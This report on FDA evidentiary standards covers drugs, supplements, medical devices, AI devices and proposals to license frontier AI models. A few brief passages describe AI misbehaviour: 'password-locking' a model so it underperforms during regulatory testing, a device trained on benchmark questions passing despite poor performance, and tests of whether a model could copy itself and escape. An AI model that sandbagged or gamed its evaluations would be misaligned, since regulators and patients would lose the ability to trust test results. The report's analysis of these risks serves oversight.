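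In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which could come from laboratory work or from a related use of the drug. Cancer researchers used this option more than most. One developer told BioSpace, in *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, that she had not run two trials for an approval since a debate about the question in the 1990s.

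*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued the studies behind every novel drug that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017 on, the most common number of studies per approval was one. The average was about 17, with 6,763 studies for roughly 400 drugs, so a minority of drugs must have had a great many. Companies also paid for a growing share of the studies. Kaplan worries that the evidence is getting weaker, although a count of studies cannot show whether they have become larger or better.

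The FDA went further in 2025 and 2026. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for drugs that fit the government's priorities, promising a decision within one or two months. That September it said that for some very rare genetic diseases it could accept a single trial without a control group, if other evidence supported the result. On February 18, 2026, Commissioner Martin Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the default for new drugs in general. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) notes that this includes drugs for common diseases.

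Five days later the agency published draft guidance for treatments tailored to individual patients. Because nobody can run an ordinary controlled trial of a treatment designed for one person's mutation, the guidance relies instead on a "plausible mechanism", an account of how the treatment corrects the known cause of the disease.

Makary and Prasad argued that with modern methods one good trial can replace two, and that requiring only one by default would reduce costs and bring drugs to patients sooner. They also predicted a "surge" in drug development. Worst Pills, Best Pills objected that they gave no evidence for this prediction. BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) also doubted it, and implied that the officials were presenting an existing practice as new. If so many drugs already needed only one trial, the new default should matter mainly in fields where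 the FDA still usually asked for two.

Former FDA officials told Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, that they were uneasy about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. A journal article does not bind the FDA as a regulation would, so a company that plans a single trial is relying on future officials to keep to the policy. Companies seem willing to take that risk. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (December 3, 2026) advised them on how to plan supplies under the one-trial standard.

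The agency has also tried to speed up the earlier stages. In June 2026 it set out plans covering everything from the first human tests to the final trials (FDA, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026). A pilot that began in September pairs drug companies with research institutions to get drugs into human testing sooner (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026).

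Despite these changes, the sponsor still bears the burden of proof, and a drug still stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The agency has lowered the standard of proof, and for drugs with accelerated approval it has let sponsors provide part of the proof after approval.

### A pass mark for each disease

An FDA lawyer told Seidman in the 1970s, "If thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today." In 2006 the FDA approved thalidomide for multiple myeloma, another cancer of the blood, with strict controls to keep it from pregnant women. The drug was just as dangerous, but these patients had much more to gain from it than people who wanted a sleeping pill.

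The same reasoning can apply to how much evidence is required. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) expanded Montazerhodjat and Lo's earlier calculation to find the trial size and pass mark that would do the least total harm for each of 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. In the resulting trial for pancreatic cancer, a useless drug would have a 23.9 to 27.8 percent chance of passing, depending on the assumptions. For prostate cancer, which kills far fewer of the people who have it, the chance would be 1.2 to 1.5 percent.

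A rough example shows why the best pass mark varies so much. If 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 good ones were each tested in a trial that gives a good drug a 90 percent chance of passing at the usual 2.5 percent standard, the FDA would approve 25 useless drugs and refuse 100 good ones. If it relaxed the standard to 25 percent without changing the trials, it would approve 250 useless drugs and refuse only about 5 good ones. The change would add 225 false approvals and prevent about 95 false refusals, so it would be worthwhile if a false refusal does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false approval. That could easily be true for a disease that kills most patients within a year, but not for a mild disease with good treatments.

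The calculation's main weakness is that it takes the supply of drugs as given. Isakov and colleagues assumed that a drug entering the trial had a 50% chance of working. But if a useless drug had more than a one-in-four chance of approval, companies would have a reason to test drugs they did not believe in, and the share of useless ones would rise. Patients with a fatal disease might also end up with several approved drugs and no good way to tell which worked.

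The FDA's new default is the same for every disease. A single trial at the usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing, before counting the confirmatory evidence. By Isakov and colleagues' figures, this is too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the chance should be about ten times as high, and too lenient for prostate cancer, where it should be just over half as high.

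## Supplements and medical devices: other burdens under the same agency

The FDA demands stronger proof for a new drug than for most other products it oversees. A company can sell a herbal stimulant without seeking the agency's approval, and a company with new software for reading X-rays usually has to show only that the software resembles a product already on sale.

### Supplements: the FDA has to prove the danger

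Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, makers of vitamins, minerals, herbs and similar products that people swallow do not have to show the FDA that their products work. They also do not have to show that an ingredient is safe if it was already on sale in the United States by October 15, 1994. For a newer ingredient, the company generally sends the agency its safety evidence 75 days before sale and can then sell it without an answer, much as drug companies could after 60 days under the 1938 Act.

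To remove a supplement from the market, the FDA must show that the supplement presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests. The Act puts the burden of proof on the government for every element of the case and requires courts to decide the question afresh. In a drug case, courts must accept the agency's findings if substantial evidence supports them.

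The hardest test of the law was ephedra, a Chinese herb also called ma huang. It contains ephedrine, a stimulant that speeds up the heart and raises blood pressure, and companies sold it for weight loss and energy, often mixed with caffeine. The FDA was receiving reports of injuries by 1993. In June 1997, after receiving more than 800, it proposed to limit the dose and ban mixtures with other stimulants. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office then found that the agency had based the dose limit on only 13 of the reports, and in 2000 the FDA withdrew most of the proposal.

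The auditors' point was reasonable, because a report that someone took ephedra and then had a stroke does not show that ephedra caused it. About 12 million Americans were using these products by 1999. If 1 in 10,000 similar people had a stroke each year, about 1,200 users would have had one each year even if ephedra were harmless. Only a very large trial could have distinguished those strokes from any that ephedra caused, and nobody was required to run one.

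Companies did not have to report their customers' complaints to the FDA either. Metabolife, the leading seller, told the agency in 1998 that it knew of no harm from its product. In 2002 it handed over records of more than 14,000 complaints, and one of its founders, Michael Ellis, later went to prison for lying to the FDA.

In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died of heatstroke after a training session, and the medical examiner said ephedra had contributed. The same month, the research organisation RAND published a government-commissioned review of ephedra. In controlled trials, people on ephedra lost about two pounds a month more than people on placebo, and had at least twice the odds of side effects such as palpitations. RAND's reviewers also read more than 16,000 reports of harm and found two deaths and nine strokes with records good enough to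 rule out other likely causes. The FDA had reports of about 155 deaths, so in nearly all of them nobody could tell whether ephedra was responsible.

The agency banned ephedra supplements in a rule that took effect in April 2004, about eleven years after the early reports and nearly seven years after its first proposal. It did not need an exact death rate because it argued that even a modest risk was unreasonable for so little benefit. When a product's benefit B is close to zero, so is the threshold B/(B + H).

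Nutraceutical, a Utah company that sold a low-dose product, challenged the ban. In April 2005 a federal judge ruled in its favour. She reasoned that by weighing risks against benefits, the FDA was in effect making sellers prove that a supplement had some benefit, which Congress had not required. She also found no adequate evidence of harm at 10 milligrams a day or less. The Tenth Circuit reversed her decision in August 2006, holding that deciding whether a risk is unreasonable requires considering the benefits. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2007.

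Under the drug law, the same evidence would have kept ephedra off the market from the start, because the trials were too small to show it was safe. In 2006 Congress required supplement makers to report serious injuries to the FDA within 15 business days, but it left the burden of proof on the government.

### Devices: approval or resemblance

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA authority to review medical devices before sale. Congress passed the law after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had caused serious infections. Devices range from leg braces to pacemakers, so the law sorts them into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, the least risky, mostly register with the agency and follow general rules on manufacturing and reporting injuries. Class III devices need full premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence.

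Most Class II devices take a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the companies' estimates of the cost of dealing with the FDA's requirements averaged $24 million for this route and $75 million for full approval.

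| | Supplements | 510(k) devices | Class III devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | Usually nobody before sale | The maker | The maker |
| Who has to persuade | The government | The maker | The maker |
| To what standard | Significant or unreasonable risk | Substantial equivalence to a device on sale | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Who decides | The FDA by regulation, or a court | The FDA | The FDA |
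| Default rule | On sale | Off sale until the FDA clears it | Off sale until the FDA approves it |

510(k) is weak because the older device used for comparison may never have been proven to do much itself. Devices on sale before 1976 could serve as the comparison, and each newly cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next. Suppose each version were 3 percent less accurate than the one before, and no one considered the difference substantial. After ten versions, the device would be 26 percent less accurate than the original, even though every maker had met its burden of proof.

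### What happened when the FDA asked for less

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, tested whether injuries rise when the FDA moves a type of device to a lower class, as they should if more proof always made products safer. The study compared device types that the agency had moved with similar types that it had not.

Rogers found 12 types of device, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the FDA had moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Patents and applications to the FDA rose by 140 to 337 percent, depending on the comparison group, from a base of about eight patents and one application a year for each type. The number of companies applying for the first time rose by 600 percent, from one every ten years to about seven.

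Serious injuries did not change consistently after these moves. But the study had only 12 cases and could easily have missed an increase, and Rogers's preferred comparison suggested that more patients were hospitalized. The results therefore don't show that clinical evidence for Class III devices adds nothing.

The more surprising result came from devices such as ventilator tubing, which moved from Class II to Class I and so no longer needed clearance. Reported hospitalisations fell 61 to 71 percent compared with what Rogers would otherwise have expected. Prices for procedures using the devices fell by about a third.

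Rogers attributes the improvement in safety to the makers becoming easier to sue. In the 1990s a company whose device had gone through 510(k) could often defend itself in court by pointing to its compliance with the FDA's requirements. It lost that defence when the device moved to Class I, so it had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was greater among large companies, which fits this explanation because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying its victims. (Metabolife filed for bankruptcy in 2005 while facing lawsuits over ephedra.) In a later round of deregulation in 2015, the makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not improve.

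In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, the economist Matthew Fiedler pointed out a serious problem with an earlier version of the study. The FDA's injury database had expanded in stages, adding reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, and many of the moves to Class I happened at around the same time. A comparison of injuries before and after a move may therefore partly reflect changes in who was reporting. Rogers has since checked the results against the number of procedures that used each device and found a similar drop, but that doesn't correct for a change in who files reports.

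The 2015 result fits the liability explanation, but it also fits Fiedler's, since the database was no longer expanding in the same way by then. The difference between large and small companies is better evidence for Rogers, because it is harder to see why new reporting rules would produce it.

The study also provides little evidence about new or dangerous products, because the FDA chose device types that it already considered lower-risk. Rogers estimates that the share of reports involving serious injuries rose when a device type left Class III within about 30 years of its introduction, and fell when the type was older. The threat of a lawsuit may well protect patients better than a weak review does when a product is mature and engineers understand how it fails. But review may be the only way to learn how a new product fails before many people have used it.

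### AI devices

The FDA decided in the late 1980s to treat some medical software as a device even when it runs on an ordinary computer. Vincent Brannigan, a professor of consumer economics, had told Congress in 1986 that officials seemed to think of software as "some kind of new bedpan". Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, agrees with Brannigan and compares the policy to classifying methods of peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances. But the decision means that for about thirty years some AI developers have had to satisfy the FDA before selling their products.

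The FDA authorised its first AI device in 1995. It authorised 18 in 2016 and 235 in 2024. Kim counts more than 1,200 in all, 96 percent of them through 510(k), and the total has since passed 1,500. Most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology. Of the 86 AI devices the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 84 went through 510(k), according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The other two went through De Novo, a route for low- or moderate-risk devices with nothing similar on sale.

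Kim argues that substantial equivalence makes no sense for machine learning. Two programs may both check brain scans for bleeding, but if they were trained on different data, they can fail on different patients, so the record of one is weak evidence about the other. This is a good argument against relying on resemblance. But Kim goes too far in describing 510(k) as a route designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing, since a maker must compare its device's performance with an older device's.

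In 2021, a Stanford University group reported in *Nature Medicine* on the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective tests, in which researchers run the software on old scans or records. None of the 54 devices that the group considered high-risk had a reported prospective study, which would follow new patients. A 2024 study in the same journal found no clinical validation data for 226 of 521 AI devices. Companies may have given the FDA more data than it published, but doctors choosing a device can see only what is public.

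Tests on old scans can show whether software recognises a disease, but not whether a busy radiologist will trust it too much or whether it will work on another hospital's scanner. The Stanford group trained software to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays from one hospital and found that it did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. In 2025 the FDA noted that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks do not predict how a device will behave in use, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*.

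### Approving changes in advance

Device law is designed for products that stay much the same after FDA review, and a significant change generally needs a new submission. This approach suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

In 2022 Congress let device makers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make and how it will test each one. A company might say that it will retrain its software on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95 percent of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025, and 12 of the 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 referred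 to one.

The company still has to produce the evidence, but it also decides whether its own new version has passed. As a safeguard, the FDA approves the test and the pass mark before the company knows the results. This works only for changes the company can foresee.

### The 2026 paper on generative AI

Most authorised AI devices answer a narrow question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, can respond to almost anything a patient types. The Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI.

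This depends on what counts. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June UpDoc announced clearance for what it described as the first device software that uses language models to talk to patients. The FDA had cleared it in December 2025 through the 510(k) process. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical steps, which may be why officials don't count it.

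In a 30-page discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, the FDA asked how it should review generative devices. The main difficulty is that nobody can test every conversation. If a patient could say any of 20 different things at each of ten turns, there would be about ten trillion possible conversations. The FDA concedes in the paper that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

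Medical boards likewise cannot test a doctor on every possible patient, so they set exams, require supervised practice and check on the doctor later. The FDA suggests a similar "competency-based" assessment for devices, in two steps. The maker would first run the device through benchmarks covering ten areas, including whether it recognises emergencies, flags uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and can be talked into exceeding its purpose. Sending every user to hospital would also count as a failure.

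The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The paper describes five ways to do this, in order of increasing rigour:

- running the device on records of real patients;
- "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside doctors who cannot see its answers;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

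The FDA would ask for more of this evidence if the device acted more independently or if a wrong answer could do more harm. Advice on poison ivy would need less evidence than advice on adjusting insulin. Including a line that tells patients to talk to their doctor would not move a device into a lower category.

Benchmarks of this kind can provide limited evidence. If a device recognised the emergency in all 300 of its test conversations, it could still be missing about 1 in 100, because a device with that miss rate would have a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. This calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. A device trained on the test questions could pass even if it worked poorly, a risk the paper acknowledges for public benchmarks. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test data and run parts of the assessment, according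 to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Many of these devices will run on a general-purpose model that another company built. Under the FDA's approach, the device maker has to show that the finished product is safe and effective, but nobody has to prove anything about the model separately. The device maker may not know how the model was trained, and the model's developer could change it without warning. The paper suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the developer would confidentially tell the FDA about the model's design, training data, known failures in healthcare and how it will announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file without seeing it. Drug companies already use such files for ingredients they buy from suppliers. But ingredient suppliers depend on drug makers for sales, whereas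 a large AI developer may earn little from medical devices. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

The boldest suggestion is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale. Makers could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. This resembles accelerated approval for drugs and gives companies the same weak incentive to follow up. However, monitoring after sale can be much quicker for software than a confirmatory trial is for a drug, because every conversation leaves a record and a maker can withdraw a faulty version from all users at once.

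### The responses

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, clinicians and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, welcomed the tradeoff between proof before sale and monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it has earned anything. The point about limited testing is fair. The risk of bankruptcy is a reason to worry about losing good devices, but it isn't evidence that untested devices are safe.

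Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will make the trade. She notes that earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on it. She also points out that the paper never explains how a maker should decide what its device has to achieve, and without that a pass mark is hard to set.

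In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the word "competency". The Chamber wants makers to test a device on the specific tasks it will perform, because a general label could suggest that software has a doctor's all-round ability. It also warned that sharp boundaries between risk categories would encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. Both criticisms seem right, and the FDA could accept them without asking for less evidence.

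Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the emphasis on monitoring because current standards are too loose. She said vendors should keep their products working well after sale but do not always do so. She was more worried about ordinary chatbots, which people consult about their health without FDA oversight. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, said most generative tools in healthcare are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by handling only paperwork. A strict rule for devices could push more companies to avoid regulation in this way.

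None of this is policy yet. The FDA's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington expects formal rules to take months or years, since the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

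### Sale first, in a pilot

The FDA is already letting a few companies sell first and provide the proof later, under a pilot called TEMPO. It began accepting requests to join in January 2026. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four areas, including diabetes, chronic pain, and depression or anxiety. The chosen manufacturers can supply devices that the agency has not authorised, through a new Medicare programme that pays for managing chronic conditions.

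A company has to offer evidence that its device is adequately safe and show a "reasonable expectation" that it could help patients. It also has to propose how it will collect data and report injuries, perhaps every six months. The FDA expects it to use those data to apply for ordinary authorisation later. It is unclear how much evidence a company needs to be admitted, as ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* pointed out before the pilot opened.

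One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. Its product, Unpacked, is on the market without FDA authorisation, according to Innolitics. The pilot is only for devices without the potential for serious risk. It is hard to say whether therapy for depression qualifies, because some patients are suicidal and a bad answer could do great harm, although clinicians have to supervise the treatment.

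The pilot is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's recent warning that, without its clearance, there was no assurance that a blood pressure product was safe and effective. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) noted that the agency now seemed willing to let similar products reach patients without clearance if they were in the pilot.

In some ways TEMPO resembles the exemption that let Merrell hand out thalidomide, since patients receive a product before anyone has proved that it works. The FDA now knows which companies are taking part and can ask for their records, which it could not do in 1960. But companies may ask it not to enforce the rules on informed consent and ethics review, and Congress wrote the first federal consent rule for experimental drugs because of thalidomide. If a product performs poorly, the agency can resume enforcing the law without having to withdraw an approval,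 though the company may resist, as Upjohn did over Panalba.

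## Proposals to approve AI models before release, 2016 to 2025

The FDA reviews an AI product only if it is a medical device. Through 2025, a company could release a general-purpose chatbot in the United States without permission from the FDA or anyone else, even if millions of people would ask it about their health. Since 2016, lawyers, researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed changing this, and many of them modeled their proposals on the FDA.

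### Models, weights and evaluations

In practice, an AI model is a computer file that holds a long list of numbers called weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a weight as a number that is adjusted in training and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides to release it, a role roughly like that of a drug's sponsor.

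A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) add in *Frontier AI Regulation* that it could have dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They wrote "could" because nobody knows what a model can do until the developer has trained and tested it. A rule that applies before then must identify frontier models another way, and most proposals use the amount of computation in training. A common threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which would take about twelve days on a cluster of computers performing 10²⁰ operations a second.

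A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet. It can then watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. Testers might ask it to break into a practice computer network or to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Such an evaluation is closer to a toxicity test than to a clinical trial, since it shows what harm the product could do but not how often that harm will happen.

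### Licences for algorithms, then for models

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, circulated "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2016, and the *Administrative Law Review* published it the next year. Tutt wanted a federal agency to keep certain complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown that they were safe and effective for their intended use. The 1962 amendments set the same rule for drugs, including the default that a product stays off sale until the agency approves it. Tutt went beyond that rule by also requiring makers to show that they had taken satisfactory measures against harmful misuse.

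Tutt compared complex drugs to "black-box" algorithms, whose workings are hard to explain. The comparison is partly right, because the FDA has approved drugs that trials showed to work even though nobody fully understood how. But those trials tested each drug for a stated use, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency be created that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would audit the results. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

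That July, Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out how licensing might work. A developer would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and would lose it if it could no longer show that it met safety standards. The standards would cover risk assessment, outside scrutiny, safeguards at release and monitoring afterwards. This is a lighter burden of proof than the one Tutt proposed, because the developer has to show that it followed the standards rather than that the model is safe. The protection a licence gave would therefore depend on the standards, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that nobody yet had a robust set of evaluations to base them on.

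They also thought that licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023 and should wait for evidence that models might cause large-scale harm and that milder rules would not be enough. Supporters of licensing would therefore have to show that it was needed before a law placed the burden of proof on developers.

The paper also considered requiring a licence to train a model. A rule that applied only at release would miss earlier risks, since a thief could steal the weights before then, and a developer might use a model internally for months without selling it. Drug law had a similar gap before 1962, which let Merrell hand out thalidomide without approval.

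The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, drew on the FDA's treatment of the riskiest medical devices. It proposed that developers of general-purpose models supply evidence of safety at several points before and after release, to a regulator with the FDA's power to inspect a company's data and systems. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, suggested that the less demanding 510(k) route for devices could be a guide for limited-risk AI systems, but warned that even this might slow or discourage development.

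### A certificate for every large model

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes an approval process in much more detail, borrowing mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. It would apply to any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ operations:

- Before training, the developer describes the model and predicts how capable it will be at various points. It also shows that its data centres are secure enough for a model of that kind.
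- During training, which takes months, the regulator compares the model with the predictions and can order a pause. The two sides use the time to agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one.
- After training, the developer runs the experiments. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, without telling the developer which.
- If the model passes, the regulator issues a certificate that says where and how the developer may use it. Tests, inspections and incident reports continue after release.

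The regulator has to approve each step, so if it does nothing, the developer can't release the model or even begin to train it.

The list of requirements is the difficult part. The FAA requires a two-engine aeroplane to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway. It also limits the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches. Engineers can measure the climb gradient and calculate the expected casualties, but nobody knows how to write a complete list of such requirements for a frontier model. Salvador admits this and rates it among the "deep" problems that could make the whole scheme fail.

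The threshold is another serious problem. By one estimate that Salvador cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using an eighth as many, and would not need a certificate. The regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then soon be supervising small companies and universities.

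Salvador recommends the FAA's process partly because American airlines have had so few deaths. But that record doesn't include two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX outside the United States, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after Boeing obtained an exemption from one requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems.

### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell examined pre-release approval for AI in "An FDA for AI?" (2024). They use "approval regulation" to mean a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments the applicant must carry out. They think a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier models badly, but they do not reject approval regulation for AI.

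Approval works for drugs partly because the FDA is harder to satisfy than a company's own managers, so companies do more testing than they would choose to. Companies also have a reason to behave well, because patents expire and most of the profit comes from new drugs, so even a rich company will soon need the FDA's approval again. Frontier developers are in much the same position because, as Salvador points out, newer models overtake old ones every year, and a developer that lost the regulator's trust could quickly fall behind.

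There must also be few enough applicants for the regulator to supervise, and Carpenter and Ezell worried that there might be too many in AI. Salvador thinks the cost of training will keep the number small. That is probably right for the largest models, but it is less likely to hold if the threshold has to fall as methods improve.

The other conditions are harder for AI to meet. The first is that the regulator must be able to define the product. A drug application covers a particular substance at a stated dose for a stated use, and the pills in the pharmacy are the same as those in the trial. An AI model can change after approval because the developer trains it further or a customer connects it to other software. Its performance can also improve without any change to its weights. Researchers found, for instance, that capable models did better at many tasks when asked to reason step by step,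 and this applied immediately to models already in use.

A regulator would have to decide which changes to a model made it a new product. California's SB 1047 set the threshold at further training that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A developer could apply that rule easily, but there is no particular reason to think that a model becomes dangerous at that point.

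To approve a product, regulators must also be able to measure its risks. Carpenter and Ezell describe the risks of frontier AI as Knightian uncertainty, the condition that Solum called ignorance, in which nobody can put a probability on a harm. They write that the FDA, by contrast, operates in a "world of large samples and well-defined risks". Its reviewers can compare the number of heart attacks among patients who took a drug and patients who did not. Nobody can run the same comparison for AI catastrophes, because it would require releasing a model in only half of a very large number of countries.

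They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", in which regulators set their standards by the worst harm they have seen and assume nothing worse can happen. Drug regulators made this mistake before thalidomide, when nobody required companies to check whether a sleeping pill caused birth defects.

A third condition is that the product can harm only the people who use it. This is mostly true of drugs, so a sponsor can limit the danger by starting with a small trial. Harm from an AI model can spread to people who have never used it, so even a limited test could cause a large accident.

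Responsibility is also more divided for AI models than for drugs. A drug has one sponsor, but one company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may sell it to the public. The FDA already faces this difficulty with medical devices that run on another company's model.

Finally, the regulator has to be able to trust the evidence, most of which comes from the applicant. Upjohn kept its unfavourable studies of Panalba in its files. Volkswagen put software in 11 million cars that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned the truth in 2015 from an employee who defied supervisors' instructions. A dishonest AI developer could do something similar. *Certified Safe* cites research showing that developers can "password-lock" a model, so that it performs like a weaker one until someone enters the password. A regulator could therefore underestimate a model's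 capabilities even when testing the same file that customers will use.

The FDA has found workable answers to some of these objections, such as change plans for software that its maker expects to retrain, and confidential files for ingredients from another company. The objection that the risks can't be measured is more serious, because a regulator that can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one will either refuse everything or approve whatever comes with enough paperwork.

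Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests first. That is sensible if the tests will improve without an approval rule, but developers may have little reason to pay for tests that could only delay a release.

### Who pays for the knowledge

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues the opposite, that the rule leads companies to produce the knowledge. The institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor". It admires the FDA's control over entry to the market. It credits Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the project, with the point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

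Without such a rule, a company that paid for a rigorous study could lose sales to a competitor that did not. The history of drugs mostly supports the institute's argument, since sponsors learned to run controlled trials only after 1962, when they could no longer sell a new drug without them. So the lack of good tests for AI is not in itself a reason to delay the rule.

Bradford Hill's streptomycin trial had shown how to test a drug's efficacy fourteen years before Congress required drug makers to prove it. No test of a frontier model has comparable standing, and an approval rule might lead to the invention of one or just to a great deal of documentation.

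AI Now has doubts about approving general-purpose models. It thinks FDA-style rules fit best with finished applications, where a regulator can ask whether the product works as intended. It may be impossible to identify every possible harm from the underlying model in advance, and the institute suggests that the rules for systemic risk in banking could be a better guide. It would still require developers to document these models, including their training data, so that companies building on them could test their own products.

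It also criticizes AI policy for concentrating on safety and neglecting effectiveness. The criticism is fair, because the acceptable level of risk, B/(B + H), depends on the benefit as much as on the harm. It is harder to say what a developer should have to prove about a product that people use for homework, programming and companionship.

Opponents think any such rule would do more harm than good. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, said licensing and an "FDA for algorithms" would lead to "technological stagnation". The fall in new drugs after 1962 is some of the best evidence for their worry, though economists still disagree about how much of the fall the law caused.

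### SB 1047: from assurance to care

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early versions exempted developers from most of the bill's duties if they could give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not have hazardous abilities. Amendments proposed in a State Assembly committee removed this "limited duty exemption".

The bill the legislature passed in August covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training, the developer had to protect the model from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. It could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of a "critical harm". These harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill excluded harm from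 information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to the later idea of marginal risk.

Under the proposal, nobody in government would have to approve a release. The developer would assess its own model, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance. If the Attorney General did nothing, the model could stay on the market. The developer would have to produce evidence, as a drug's sponsor does, but the state would have to persuade a court.

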